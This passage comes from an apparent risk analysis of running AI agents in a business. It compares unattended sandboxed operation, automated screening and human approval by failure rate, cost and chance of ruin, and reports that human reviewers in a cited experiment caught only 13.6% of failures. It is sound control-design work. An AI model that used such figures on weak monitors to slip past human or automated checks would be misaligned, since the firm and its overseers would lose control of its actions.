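| Unattended in the sandbox | 0.09% | 0.6% | $1.36 million | $1.28 million |
| Unattended in the sandbox, with 1,000 reviews | Below 0.01% | Below 0.01% | $1.48 million | $1.43 million |

The annual results include the 4% capital charge but not the cost of the sandbox.

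Without a sandbox, the best choice changes from screening to full approval, because screening now exceeds the cap. A failure rate only 3% higher than assumed would have been enough to cause this. Since the firm can't know the rate that precisely, it should apply the cap to a cautious estimate instead of its best guess. At the doubled rates, keeping to the cap would reduce the value of the business from $25.6 million with screening to $23.2 million with full approval.

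With the sandbox, the choice stays the same. The most the firm should pay for the sandbox rises from about $380,000 to $550,000 a year, because the alternatives have become worse.

The switch to full approval makes sense only if people stop 95% of failures. If they stop 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment, full approval has a 16% chance of ruin over ten years even at the original rates. Screening that stops 89% would have a 4.3% chance after the rates doubled, and would still pass. A firm that responded to a higher failure rate by replacing screening with human approval could therefore increase its risk of ruin.

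The sandbox result depends on failures being independent. If a faulty model update had a 1% annual chance of causing three $4 million failures in the same week, the firm would have at least a 9.6% chance of ruin over ten years and would exceed its cap. An automatic halt after the first failure would reduce this danger if it stopped every agent before the next failure began.
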